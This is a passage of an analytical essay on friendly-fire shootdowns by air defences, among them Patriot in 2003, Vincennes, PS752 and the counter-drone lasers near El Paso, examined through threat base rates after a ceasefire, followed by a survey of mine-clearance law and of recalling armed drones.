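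The task force's diagnosis is close to the base-rate argument. It found that Patriot's largely automatic protocol, and the training that taught operators to trust the software, suited heavy missile attacks but were poorly suited to skies full of friendly aircraft. Hawley learned from one of the manufacturer's engineers that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system built to defend against a nuclear missile attack at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where traffic is denser and easier to misread.

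### What the Army changed

In the first reform after the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force, which controls Patriot's engagements, forbade the batteries to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Ralston had calculated much the same rule, never to engage, for a sky in which 99% of aircraft are friendly. The order's effect on missile defence was never tested, because there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot at.

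In 2004 the general who led the Army's air-defence centre asked for a study of why operators had trusted the system so completely. Hawley's team found that the problem predated the war. Tests had shown that Patriot misclassified tracks, but neither software upgrades nor training had fully dealt with it. Designers had automated what they could and left the rest to the operators, without checking whether people could do it. Training consisted largely of drills, and the Army's personnel practices put inexperienced people in key posts. When Patriot entered service in the 1980s, crews had guidance not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews needed the mode against ballistic missiles, and the Army came out of that war overconfident.

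The Army then developed new software and tested a larger command post, so that two people in a van would no longer make the decision alone. Hawley writes that fratricides and the conditions that produce them were still "all-too-frequent" in the 2006 trial of both. Army evaluators concluded that the new software required more of its operators than the training standard prepared them for.

By 2017 the reforms had gone further but were incomplete. The Army had added oversight to the firing decision, put incidents like those of 2003 into its courses, and taught trainees how to question the system's classification. Restrictions like the Air Force's wartime ones were still in force. But courses were not much longer, and crews still moved on before they became proficient. In tests of new software, similar mistakes still happened, especially when events did not follow the expected scenario, according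 to Hawley. This is discouraging for truces, which also depart from the expected scenario.

Britain's remedies were cheaper and more specific. The RAF's senior commander asked for an identification friend or foe (IFF) check with a control authority after every take-off, and for a cockpit warning that covers every way the IFF equipment can fail. The Ministry of Defence was implementing both measures in 2004.

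### Iran Air flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing about 290 people. The United States was not a party to the Iran-Iraq War. Its navy was escorting tankers through the Gulf under peacetime rules of engagement, according to the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). But Vincennes was in a gun battle with Iranian boats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that fighter jets also used.

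The captain of Vincennes made the decision to fire, and the ship's automated data on the airliner were correct. Tapes from Aegis, the ship's combined radar and weapon-control system, show the airliner climbing steadily inside its air corridor. The airliner was sending an identification friend or foe (IFF) code in the mode that civil aircraft use, but an operator matched it to a military code that Iranian F-14 fighters had used. The military signal probably came from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because the operator had left the equipment's range setting there while the airliner flew on.

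A second operator then reported that the supposed F-14 was descending towards the ship, although his console showed it climbing. The officer advising the captain passed this on without checking his own display. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people under stress unconsciously distort data to fit the story they expect. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, concluded that the captain might have held fire if he had relied only on the system's data.

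Figures in the Department of Defense report allow a rough check on the crew's expectation. At least 1,775 airline flights passed through the regional control centre in one week that July. Ten civil flights were scheduled to leave Bandar Abbas on the day of the shootdown, and the report has eight entries for F-14 patrols from there between 25 June and 2 July. An unknown aircraft over the Gulf was therefore far more likely to be an airliner than an F-14. The odds that an aircraft leaving Bandar Abbas was an airliner rather than an F-14 were perhaps ten to one. They were lower if it was heading out across the strait, because all but one of that day's civil flights were domestic.

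A base rate therefore depends heavily on which aircraft one counts. Even if the aircraft had been a fighter, it might only have been on patrol. F-4s had carried out the Iranian air force's last confirmed attack on a ship, five months earlier. The crew treated the chance that the aircraft was an F-14 as the chance that it was attacking. A truce invites the same mistake of judging what an aircraft is doing by what it is. In their defence, the crew were already under fire from Iranian boats. Iranian fighters had taken off during a similar battle in April, and intelligence had warned of an attack over the holiday weekend.

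The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about the importance of the false report that the aircraft was descending. General George Crist, head of Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal, while Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it probably made no difference. Crowe argued that without the F-14 label, the track would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. If Crowe was right, the default label caused the shootdown, and more careful operators would not have saved the airliner.

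Other causes were unrelated to the threat rate. The flight left 27 minutes late, and the ships had too little current information on airline schedules. The ships did not make clear in their radio warnings which aircraft they were addressing, and the airliner's pilot was probably not listening to the distress frequency. The captain had less than four minutes between first hearing of the aircraft and firing, and one of the ship's guns jammed in that time.

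### A protection mission and a missile alert

The shootdown closest to peacekeeping happened over northern Iraq in April 1994 and involved no automated weapon. Two US F-15 pilots mistook two US Army Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard, according to GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the US Congress's audit office. The Black Hawks belonged to Operation Provide Comfort, which protected the Kurds after the 1991 war, and were carrying American, British, French and Turkish officers and Kurdish representatives.

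An airborne radar aircraft controlled the fighters, whose pilots thought they were attacking Soviet-designed Mi-24 "Hind" helicopters, according to New World Encyclopedia's *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident*. GAO found that the Air Force's investigators focused on command and control problems, including gaps in what individuals knew. A court-martial acquitted one officer, and ten others received letters ranging from counselling to reprimand, according to GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1998). No classifier was involved, yet people in a protection force mistook their own side for the former enemy years after the war.

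On 8 January 2020, an Iranian mobile air-defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 soon after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran had just fired missiles at US forces in Iraq and was on alert for retaliation, but Tehran's airport had stayed open. The unit's crew had not realigned the system after moving it, which left it 107 degrees out, as Binnie (2020) reported for the defence publisher Janes. Iran's investigators stated in their final report, quoted by Sawt Beirut, that an airliner flying west from the airport therefore appeared to be approaching Tehran from the southwest at low altitude. The operator fired after asking his command centre for permission and receiving no reply.

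Even a crew with the right base rate could have made this mistake. If they had believed that only one track in 100 was hostile, and that a low approach from that direction was 1,000 times more likely from an attacker than from an airliner, they would have put the chance of an attack at 91%. They would have reasoned correctly from false evidence. But airliners were leaving that airport, and a crew who had the departure times could have asked whether one was missing from the screen. Iran's account describes an operator's decision, with no sign that the system fired by itself.

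Iran investigated its own forces, and its findings are disputed. Its civil aviation body blamed an operator's mistake, according to Reuters' *Iran's final report blames air defence operator error for Ukraine plane crash* (2021). Ukraine's foreign minister called the report a cynical attempt to hide the true reasons, Sawt Beirut reported. The Government of Canada's own analysis, *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752*, also examines why Iran left its airspace open.

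### Losses under attack since 2024

On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from the aircraft carrier it was escorting in the Red Sea. Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing drones and cruise missiles at the group, and the cruiser mistook the jet for another anti-ship missile, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Both crew members ejected. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that a second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind another F/A-18.

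The cruiser's crew was right to expect an attack that night, but did not know that this aircraft was coming in to land on its own carrier, which is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly. In findings released in December 2025, the Navy's investigators blamed a lack of integrated training, group cohesion and "forceful backup", meaning crew members who speak up when they doubt a decision. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) summarises their report.

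In March 2026, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three US F-15Es during an attack by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a preliminary statement from the day after the shootdown, gives no cause and does not describe the role of automation, so the case cannot yet support any explanation.

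First accounts of a shootdown deserve particular caution. Soon after the Vincennes shootdown, Crowe said the airliner had been outside its corridor, diving, and flying at more than 500 miles an hour. The Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Fogarty's investigation contradicted all three claims.

### Weighing the explanations

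| Loss | Who or what decided to fire | Threat expected | Failure of identification | Coordination and training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Ship's captain | F-14 attack | IFF code from another aircraft | Nobody checked the altitude; poor schedule information |
| Black Hawks, 1994 | Fighter pilots | Iraqi helicopters | Wrong helicopter type | Command and control problems |
| Tornado, 2003 | Crew, following the software's label | Anti-radiation missile | Dead IFF; classification rules too broad | Isolated battery; training to trust the system |
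| F/A-18, 2003 | Automatic mode, after a misjudged order (disputed) | Ballistic missile | False or misread track | Reports that reinforced one another |
| Flight 752, 2020 | Operator | Attack on Tehran | Radar out of line by 107 degrees | No reply from command |
| F/A-18, 2024 | Ship's crew | Houthi cruise missile | Jet identified as a missile | Little integrated training; weak backup |
| Three F-15Es, 2026 (preliminary) | Not established | Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones | Not established | Not established |

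Broken identification equipment has the strongest single piece of evidence, the British board's finding that one IFF reply would have saved the Tornado, but it cannot be the whole explanation. The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted mode "performed very poorly" throughout the war, as it had in many exercises. Many other aircraft must therefore have failed to answer a query, and nearly all of them landed safely. The Tornado was shot down because the software's rules classified a descending track that did not reply as a missile. The danger of a broken IFF set therefore depends on what threat is expected.

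Coordination failed in every case with a completed inquiry. These failures are hard to separate from a crew's wrong expectations, since crews learn from other units both what is in the sky and how much of it is friendly. The isolated Patriot battery and the Iranian operator lacked both kinds of information. Better communication links would probably have helped in each case. But poor communication explains little by itself, because it is probably also common in large military operations that end well.

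Weak training is another explanation for the shootdowns, and a corrected threat score would not fix it. The Patriot crews had practised recognising threats but had hardly practised recognising false alarms, so their training left them expecting real threats and poorly prepared to spot false ones. Gettysburg's crew had trained too little with the carrier group whose aircraft they had to recognise.

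The evidence for a wrong threat expectation is strongest for Patriot, where an official panel found a mismatch between the system's design and the traffic it faced, and where counts are available to check that finding. The evidence is weaker elsewhere because Vincennes, Gettysburg and Kuwait were under attack and Iran had good reason to expect a strike, so their crews' expectations were not outdated. No investigation compares the same battery before and after a fall in the threat rate, and none of these cases is known to involve a learned classifier. The cases support the view that a force will often hit friends when friendly traffic is dense and threats are few. It is a further inference that a system tuned in war keeps overreacting after a truce.

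The cases don't show that either people or machines are safer judges. Patriot's operators followed software that was wrong, while the operators on Vincennes misread software that was right. Over northern Iraq, people made the mistake without any automated recommendation. Putting a person in charge of the shot is therefore not enough unless that person has better information than the machine and time to use it. Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly prepared crew is in practice fully automatic.

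### The decisions nobody investigates

Investigations start after a shootdown, so they can show how common a fault is among shootdowns, but not how often that fault leads to one, which is what an army needs to know. An inquiry can establish that the Tornado's IFF was not working, but judging how dangerous that failure is also requires a count of the other aircraft that returned safely with the same fault.

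A full record would cover four outcomes, and for Patriot in 2003 it is possible to fill in a rough version.

| | Enemy missile | Friendly sortie |
|---|---|---|
| Fired | 9 | 2 |
| Held fire | At least 6 | About 41,000 |

The table omits the most useful number, which is how often the software labelled a friendly aircraft as a missile and the crew held fire. The 41,000 sorties cannot substitute for it, because no battery ever considered firing on most of them. If the software mislabelled two friendly aircraft during the war and the crews fired on both, the crews caught none of its mistakes. If it mislabelled 200 and the crews held fire on 198, they caught 99%. Both cases would produce the same two losses, but the first calls for different crews and the second for different software. The enemy column is also uncertain because, according to the Arms Control Association, the Army's own history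 does not fully explain why Patriot did not fire at several Iraqi missiles.

The Vincennes investigation includes a rare, though partial, count of encounters in which crews held fire. In the month before the shootdown, US ships in the Gulf radioed 150 challenges to aircraft, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. There were well over a thousand airline flights a week, so the crews were evidently good at leaving airliners alone. The day before the shootdown, USS Halsey warned off a threatening F-14 without shooting it down. But the same record could mislead an operator into assuming that a challenged aircraft was military, because five in six of those challenged earlier were Iranian military aircraft. Mild responses could also be dangerous. The Department of Defense investigators found that when USS Halyburton challenged a British Airways flight landing at Dubai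 in June 1988, the pilot turned as directed and had a near miss with another airliner.

Accidents in which a force fails to fire distort the record in the other direction. After an Iraqi attack hit USS Stark by mistake in May 1987, the Navy revised its rules to stress that captains need not wait for an enemy to shoot first. Fogarty listed the Stark attack among the reasons for the decision to fire on the airliner 14 months later. In 2003, after Patriot shot down friendly aircraft in two incidents, an order left the system almost unable to fire. A force that sets its firing threshold from accident reports will tend to correct for its most recent mistake.

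Near misses are seldom recorded. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls with Patriot's automatic mode in the 1991 war, which led to no change in approach. Investigators examined the near miss of the second F/A-18 in the Red Sea because the first had crashed. Hawley judges that specialists can predict very well what kinds of mistakes such systems will make, but can hardly predict their timing or number. He had warned the Army about relying on Patriot's automation in a 1992 working paper. Twelve years later, a technical specialist on the Army's inquiry told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened in Iraq.

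## Counter-drone incidents at borders, bases and in peacekeeping

Unlike an airliner, a small drone often has no flight plan, transponder or pilot who may answer the radio, so a counter-drone crew can't rely on most of the checks that might have prevented the shootdowns of crewed aircraft. Drones are also common in peacetime and during truces, when police, smugglers, monitors and hobbyists all fly them.

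### Why drones are hard to identify

The distance at which a radar first detects an object grows with the fourth root of the energy the object reflects. If a drone reflects a thousandth as much as a light aircraft, a radar that detects the aircraft at 50 kilometres will detect the drone at about 9. A drone flying towards the radar at 30 metres a second would arrive about five minutes later. Hills and buildings can shorten that warning further because small drones fly low. A radar sensitive enough to detect drones will also detect birds and balloons, which can reflect about as much energy.

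Few small drones carry IFF, so failure to reply to an IFF query is even weaker evidence of a threat for a drone than for a crewed aircraft. If 95% of harmless drones fail to reply, the likelihood ratio is at most about 1.05, which barely raises the probability of a threat.

Recognising a drone's model doesn't help a crew much in judging its operator's intentions. Glen VanHerck, a retired general who led US Northern Command until 2024, said in CBS News' *Why is the U.S. government exploring using high-energy lasers* that over 80% of the drones encountered around the world are commercial. If 80% of hostile drones and 80% of harmless ones were commercial, a crew could infer nothing about the operator's intentions from knowing that a drone is commercial. Its flight path can be just as ambiguous, because a spotter, a ceasefire monitor and a journalist may all have drones hovering over the same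 checkpoint.

The best evidence often comes from outside the sensor, such as a list of announced flights. But the value of a list depends on what share of the drones are hostile. Suppose 100 drones pass a post each week and friendly operators forget to announce one flight in ten. During the fighting, 50 of the drones are hostile. The unannounced drones are the 50 hostile ones and five friendly ones, so an unannounced drone is hostile 91% of the time. After a truce, only one of the 100 is hostile, and operators still forget to announce one flight in ten, so about ten friendly flights go unannounced. An unannounced drone is now hostile only 9% of the time.

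### The laser near El Paso

In the second week of February 2026, a US counter-drone crew fired a military laser near El Paso, Texas. Late on 10 February, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered the city's airspace closed for ten days but reopened it within hours. Medical evacuation flights had to divert to Las Cruces, about 45 miles away, according to Michigan Public's *El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology* (2026), an NPR report.

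Personnel from Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the US border agency, fired the laser. DefenseScoop's *Customs and Border Protection personnel — not U.S. troops — used military laser* (2026) reports that the military's border task force had trained them and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had approved transferring the equipment. The task force's own troops had no authority to shoot down drones in that area.

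Accounts conflict over what, if anything, was hit. The Trump administration said that Mexican cartel drones had crossed the border and that the military had disabled them. According to Arab News' *US military shoots down government drone in Texas accident, congressional aides say* (2026), a congressional aide told Reuters that CBP had reportedly taken down four suspected cartel drones. Funk and Toropin (2026) wrote in the Associated Press story *Our heads are exploding* that "nothing was hit". An unnamed US official told NPR that the target now appeared to have been a Mylar party balloon, and several sources told CBS News that the laser had brought down at least one party balloon.

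The best-supported account is that CBP shot at balloons. Several outlets reported this, and two months later DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, FAA sign safety agreement over counter-drone laser* (2026) still described the object as "later identified as Mylar balloons". However, the outlets' sources were anonymous and may have been the same few officials. The other versions may be partly consistent with this account. The "four suspected cartel drones" could be what CBP believed it was shooting at, and "nothing was hit" could mean that no drone was hit, although the Associated Press gives no source for that sentence.

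After a classified briefing, Senator Maria Cantwell wrote in a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) that the laser deployments did not appear to have served their purpose of "mitigating specific drone threats". Her statement is consistent with the lasers having hit balloons or missed, but hard to reconcile with their having shot down four cartel drones. In a letter asking three inspectors general to investigate, Senator Tammy Duckworth (2026) wrote that the administration has said the Texas incidents are classified.

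CBP had good reason to expect cartel drones but much less reason to expect an attack. Officials counted more than 27,000 drones within 500 metres of the southern border in the last six months of 2024, or about 150 a day, according to Funk and Toropin. But Austin Doctor, who studies terrorism and technology at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, told CBS News that the cartels mainly used drones for surveillance and had not used armed ones inside the United States. Cartels may therefore have flown a high share of the drones, with close to none about to attack anyone. An operator who assumes a drone is about to attack because it probably belongs to a cartel repeats the mistake of the Vincennes crew.

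### The border agency's own drone

On 25 February, about two weeks later, soldiers used a laser to shoot down a CBP drone near Fort Hancock, some 50 miles from El Paso. Officials confirmed that the drone was small and that the weapon was a LOCUST laser made by AeroVironment (Altman and Newdick, 2026, *Drone That LOCUST Laser Shot Down On Border Was Small*). Reuters had identified the same type of laser in the El Paso incident.

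DefenseScoop's *Troops downed Customs and Border Protection drone in Texas* reports that this time the soldiers had authority to fire, but CBP had not coordinated its flight with them. A Pentagon official, citing an initial assessment, said the troops suspected a threat because CBP had not notified them, according to *US military used a laser to shoot down a Border Protection drone*, a Washington Post story in the Daily Herald. In a joint statement, the Pentagon, the FAA and CBP called the drone "seemingly threatening" and said it was in military airspace, but they did not explain why it seemed threatening.

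Different information was missing in each of the two events, although lawmakers treated them as one failure of coordination. Near El Paso, the dispute was between the people using the laser and the FAA. The FAA said the Pentagon had not supplied the data for a safety assessment, while a Pentagon nominee told senators there had been 14 months of coordination and that the law did not require FAA approval, as Duckworth recounts. Better coordination would have protected passing aircraft from the beam, but it probably would not have kept the operators from misclassifying the balloon they targeted, because nobody files a flight plan for a balloon.

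Near Fort Hancock, the military lacked information about the drone it targeted, and a call from CBP could have saved the drone. A source told DefenseScoop that the military had coordinated that use of the laser with the FAA, so the kind of notification missing near El Paso may have been given without preventing the mistake.

If the official's assessment is right, classification also failed near Fort Hancock, because the troops took the lack of a notice as a sign of danger. The strength of that sign depends on how often CBP forgot to announce its flights, and no public account gives that figure. Many flights are likely to go unannounced in the first weeks of a ceasefire, when aid agencies, monitors and two armies are all starting to fly under arrangements new to all of them.

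### What changed on the border

On 7 and 8 March, officials tested the Army's version of the laser at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. They fired it at part of a retired Boeing 767 to measure the damage, and flew aircraft behind simulated targets to check that the weapon would not fire. The laser once shut itself off unexpectedly. The testers traced this to a signal from an unrelated aircraft approaching Albuquerque, miles away, DefenseScoop reports.

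Such a block is useful in a low-threat setting because it needs no estimate of the threat rate and a false trigger only delays a shot. But an attacker who knew how it worked might broadcast an aircraft signal to switch the laser off, so a battery expecting a real raid could not rely on it as much.

The test led to an agreement between the FAA and the Pentagon in April. The FAA (2026) says the system does not pose "undue risk to passenger aircraft". That conclusion covers what the beam might do to an aircraft but does not address whether operators can tell a smuggler's drone from a balloon or a CBP drone. A balloon sends no aircraft signal, so the safety block would not have prevented the first error, and nothing published suggests that the CBP drone was sending one. Joint training addresses the second error more directly. *Joint Task Force-Southern Border, CBP conduct counter-drone training*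 (Opromolla, 2026) reports that soldiers and CBP personnel trained together at Fort Bliss on 9 April.

In late August, the task force used the laser again, on three drones that it judged to be linked to cartels. It called the drones hostile because they were directly helping activities that put soldiers and border agents in physical danger, according to DefenseScoop's *After back-to-back airspace blunders earlier this year, border task force shoots down*. Judging a drone by its conduct is better than judging it by its absence from a list, and it resembles the rule a ceasefire needs. But the task force did not describe the activities or name the drone models, so outsiders cannot check how it applied this test.

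Military officials said in September that the laser had brought down 11 drones in under two weeks and that 75% fewer drones were probing the border, according to CBS News' *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75%* (2026). The drop may have had other causes too. If it is real, it changes the proportion of drones that are hostile. Suppose half the drones near a post had belonged to cartels. If that half shrank by 75% and the harmless drones kept flying, only one in five would now be a cartel drone. A successful defence can therefore make alarms less reliable, and as the deterrent worked, the crew would need to assume that any given drone was less likely to be a threat.

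### Peacekeepers and an Israeli drone at Kfar Kila

On 26 October 2025, eleven months into the ceasefire between Israel and Hezbollah, UN peacekeepers brought down an Israeli drone near the Lebanese border village of Kfar Kila. The UN and the Israeli army agree on this but dispute other details of the incident, according to the Associated Press report *UN, Israel army clash over drone incident* (The Pioneer, 2025).

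The peacekeepers belonged to the UN Interim Force in Lebanon (UNIFIL), which has operated in the south of the country since 1978. UNIFIL (2025) said the drone had flown over a patrol "in an aggressive manner" and the peacekeepers had used "necessary defensive countermeasures". At about 5:45 that afternoon, another Israeli drone came close to the patrol and dropped a grenade, and moments later an Israeli tank fired towards the peacekeepers. Nobody was hurt.

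The Israeli military said the first drone had been on "routine intelligence-gathering activity" and had posed no threat. Its spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, said an initial inquiry suggested that the peacekeepers had fired at the drone deliberately. He said Israeli forces had dropped a grenade towards the area where it fell, but denied that anyone had fired at UNIFIL. BBC's *UN peacekeeping force in Lebanon shoots down Israeli drone* (2025) gives both accounts.

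The UN protested to the Israeli military the next day, according to Arab News' *UN, France slam Israel after attack on UN peacekeepers in Lebanon* (2025). The French Foreign Ministry's statement *Lebanon* (2025) condemned the Israeli fire and added that Israeli forces had already targeted UNIFIL positions on 1, 2 and 11 October.

It is unclear how the patrol stopped the drone. Shoshani said the peacekeepers fired, but UNIFIL's term, "countermeasures", could also mean jamming. L'Orient Today published a photograph of a French peacekeeper carrying an anti-drone jammer on patrol in the area that month, which makes jamming plausible. A UNIFIL spokesperson told the paper that this was the first Israeli drone the force's soldiers had shot down.

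The two sides disagree about what the drone was doing and whether that justified a response. Neither says that the peacekeepers mistook it for somebody else's, so a classifier that correctly labelled it "Israeli reconnaissance drone" would not have resolved the dispute. On the Israeli account, one drone over Kfar Kila that day was gathering intelligence, and Israeli forces then dropped a grenade nearby. Drones on such different missions can look much the same from the ground. A patrol that waits to see whether a drone drops something may respond too late, while one that treats every low pass as an attack will bring down reconnaissance drones.

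The peacekeepers' expectation of danger was not obviously outdated either. If the French account of the earlier October incidents is right, Israeli forces had targeted UNIFIL three times in the preceding four weeks. Despite the formal ceasefire, the risk to this patrol was well above zero. Anyone recalibrating a system for such a place would have to estimate the threat from recent events there, because an estimate based on the truce alone would be much too low.

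Nobody was aboard the drone, so the direct loss from stopping it was small compared with shooting down a crewed aircraft. But a grenade and, on UNIFIL's account, a tank round followed. A commander who sets a firing threshold by the price of the drone alone leaves out retaliation, which can be the largest part of F, the loss from firing on something harmless.

### Tower 22 and the frigate Hessen

Two incidents in early 2024 show errors in opposite directions, although neither took place in a low-threat setting. On 28 January, an attack drone struck Tower 22, a US base in Jordan, killing three American soldiers and injuring more than 40 people. Militias had attacked US forces in the region more than 150 times since October 2023.

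Unnamed US officials at first suggested that the defenders at Tower 22 might have mistaken the drone for an American one returning to the base at about the same time. Unnamed officials later said the drone had flown too low for the base to detect it. If the crew saw the drone and assumed it was friendly, a better flight list or a lower threshold might have helped. If no sensor detected it, neither would have helped, because there was no score to correct. The incident is therefore weak evidence that a crew can grow too trusting of friendly traffic, though it clearly shows how much harm a miss can do.

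A month later, the German frigate Hessen fired two missiles at an American Reaper drone in the Red Sea, where the ship was protecting merchant vessels from Houthi attacks. Both missiles failed and fell into the sea. Germany's defence ministry said that the crew could not identify the drone and had checked with allies before firing, and that it became clear only afterwards that the drone was not hostile.

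A Reaper has a wingspan of about 20 metres, so the problem was not that the drone was small. The crew asked who owned it, as a careful operator should, but received an incomplete answer. The incident resembles Fort Hancock more than El Paso because in both the Red Sea and Fort Hancock cases, an allied operator knew whose drone it was but the people deciding whether to fire did not. In the Red Sea, however, the crew had good reason to expect an attack, as the Hessen shot down two Houthi drones the following day.

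### Fire in the first days of a truce

The best time to look for weapons still configured for war would be the first days of a ceasefire, but few cases are well documented. On 10 May 2025, India and Pakistan agreed to stop fighting. That evening, people in Srinagar heard explosions, and Omar Abdullah, chief minister of Jammu and Kashmir, wrote that air-defence units in the middle of the city had opened fire. India accused Pakistan of breaking the truce, and Pakistan denied it.

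The crews were right to stay alert if they were firing at Pakistani drones, but if some of the objects were birds, balloons or Indian drones, they may have overreacted in the way the base-rate argument predicts. The public statements don't show which happened, because they describe the firing but not what the crews hit.

No well-documented case of air defences hitting a harmless drone has emerged from the opening days of the recent truces in Gaza, Lebanon or Iran. The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that such errors are rare, because a crew that destroys a stray drone at night has little reason to announce it, and the wreckage of a cheap quadcopter may attract no attention.

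### Where the expectation of threat came from

The Texas incidents most resemble a ceasefire because they involved a weapon built for war, plenty of harmless traffic and few attacks. Two of CBS News' sources said the type of laser CBP used had already been deployed overseas but had not been considered for regular domestic use until recently. Such a system's software, settings or training course could still have been based on the threats expected overseas.

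No public account shows that machine learning contributed to either shootdown. Reports describe people who fired at a balloon or a drone because they believed it was a threat, but give no information on whether software had scored the object, what threshold the operators used or what data had trained any classifier involved. The operators may have overruled software that rated the threat as low, followed software that rated it as high, or guessed from what they saw on a screen. A new weapon, a missed phone call and fear of cartel drones could explain both shootdowns without any machine learning.

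None of these incidents can be traced specifically to a machine-learned expectation of threat. At Kfar Kila, the dispute is over whether the peacekeepers judged the drone's behaviour correctly, and no account mentions a classifier. The Hessen's crew did not know who owned the drone. At Tower 22, it is uncertain whether the defenders saw the drone at all.

To isolate an error caused by a learned expectation, investigators would need the software's original score for the object, the base rate built into that score, and a rerun of the same recording with the base rate corrected. If the corrected score fell below the firing threshold and the operators had relied on the original, the learned expectation would be a strong candidate for the cause. The Texas laser incidents would suit such an inquiry well if the crews kept their recordings, because investigators know who owned one target and have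 a likely identification for the other.

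## Rules and practice for retraining, restricting and withdrawing weapons after fighting

An army can restrict a weapon or switch it off without first finding out whether the weapon's tendency to treat things as threats came from training data, settings or the crew. States have had rules for doing this since 1907, when they agreed how to deal with sea mines after a war. Sea mines were the first widely used weapons that attacked without an operator.

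### Mines on sea and land

Hague Convention VIII (1907) covers mines that explode when a ship touches them. A free-floating mine must become harmless within an hour of leaving the control of whoever laid it, and an anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose. At the close of the war, each state must do its utmost to remove the mines it laid. A state that anchored mines off the enemy's coast must tell the enemy where they are, and each side then clears its own waters.

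The convention sets no deadline for clearance, and the duty to clear begins only when the war ends. A ceasefire can suspend a war for decades without ending it, as the Korean armistice has done since 1953.

Amended Protocol II (1996) to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) covers mines on land and fits a ceasefire better because its duties begin "without delay after the cessation of active hostilities". Whoever controls the ground must clear, remove, destroy or maintain the mines there. A side that laid mines on land it no longer controls must hand over its records and offer technical help. If the head of a United Nations peacekeeping force asks, each side must also report where its known minefields are and, as far as it can, protect the peacekeepers from them.

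The word "maintain" matters, because it lets an army keep a minefield through a truce if it fences, marks and guards the area. Anti-personnel mines that an army scatters from aircraft or artillery, or lays by hand outside such an area, must instead expire by themselves. The Protocol sets two limits:

- No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days.
- No more than one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days.

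The second limit depends on a backup called self-deactivation, in which a part the mine needs, usually its battery, runs out permanently. The limits allow up to 1,000 of every 10,000 mines to survive the first month, but only ten to remain dangerous after four months. If the two mechanisms failed independently, the backup could fail in no more than one in 100 surviving mines. In practice the two can be linked, because a dead battery may stop a mine from destroying itself but also stops it from working.

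Mines that expire have been much easier to deal with than mines that someone has to find. In January 1973, the Paris agreement on Vietnam required the United States to remove, deactivate or destroy the more than 11,000 mines it had dropped in North Vietnamese waters. American crews swept until July and set off only one, because timers had already destroyed or disabled most of the others.

The timers sometimes fail. The US Congress's audit office reported in 2002 that American forces had scattered about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War, and that a contractor clearing part of Kuwait had found well over a thousand that had not destroyed themselves. Those duds alone are more than 1% of all the mines scattered, and they came from only part of the battlefield. That is still well within the 10% limit the Protocol later set, which shows how lenient the limit is.

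Clearing mines that don't expire takes decades. Mozambique's civil war ended in 1992, and the country declared itself free of known minefields in 2015. Britain finished clearing the Falkland Islands in 2020, 38 years after the war there. The Landmine Monitor, a yearly count by campaign groups, recorded more than 5,700 people killed or injured by mines and other explosive remnants in 2023, most of them civilians.

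The 1997 Ottawa treaty went further by banning anti-personnel mines and giving its members ten years to clear the ones they had, though many have needed extensions. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have since left the treaty, citing the threat from Russia. States that expect an attack are reluctant to give up weapons that guard a border unattended, and an army at a ceasefire line may be just as reluctant to give up automatic air defence.

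### Can a drone be called back?

A mine has no receiver, so nobody can recall it or correct its software. Most armed drones have a link to an operator, and CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes this continuous link as the shared weakness of today's unmanned systems, because most of them crash or drift off course without it. A ceasefire order to the operator is enough for these drones.

The comparison with mines is closer for a drone that chooses its own target and has no radio, as Ukrainian investigators found in some V2Us. If a crew launches one five minutes before a truce, it will keep operating after the truce begins. CSIS describes the V2U as fully autonomous in one passage, but says in another that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end" autonomy on a drone. For a ceasefire, a drone's ability to receive orders after launch matters more than which description is right.

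Such a drone at least stops working quickly, because a small battery lasts about an hour rather than 120 days. But crews in Ukraine also save power by landing drones beside roads to wait for vehicles. A waiting drone that could pick its own target would effectively be a mine, and its warhead would stay dangerous after the battery died.

People can also be out of contact. The captain of the Confederate warship *Shenandoah* did not learn until August 1865 that the American Civil War had ended that spring, and he kept capturing whaling ships in the meantime. Peacemakers used to plan for such delays. The Treaty of Ghent, which ended the War of 1812 between Britain and the United States, required each side to return any ship it captured off the North American coast more than 12 days after ratification, but allowed 120 days in the most distant seas.

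A modern ceasefire could borrow that idea. Before the truce begins, both sides could stop launching weapons that cannot receive orders. If the longest-lasting of these flies for an hour, launches would need to stop at least an hour before the truce. The gap would have to be longer for sea drones or drones that wait before attacking. Crews who are out of contact would need to know the start time in advance.

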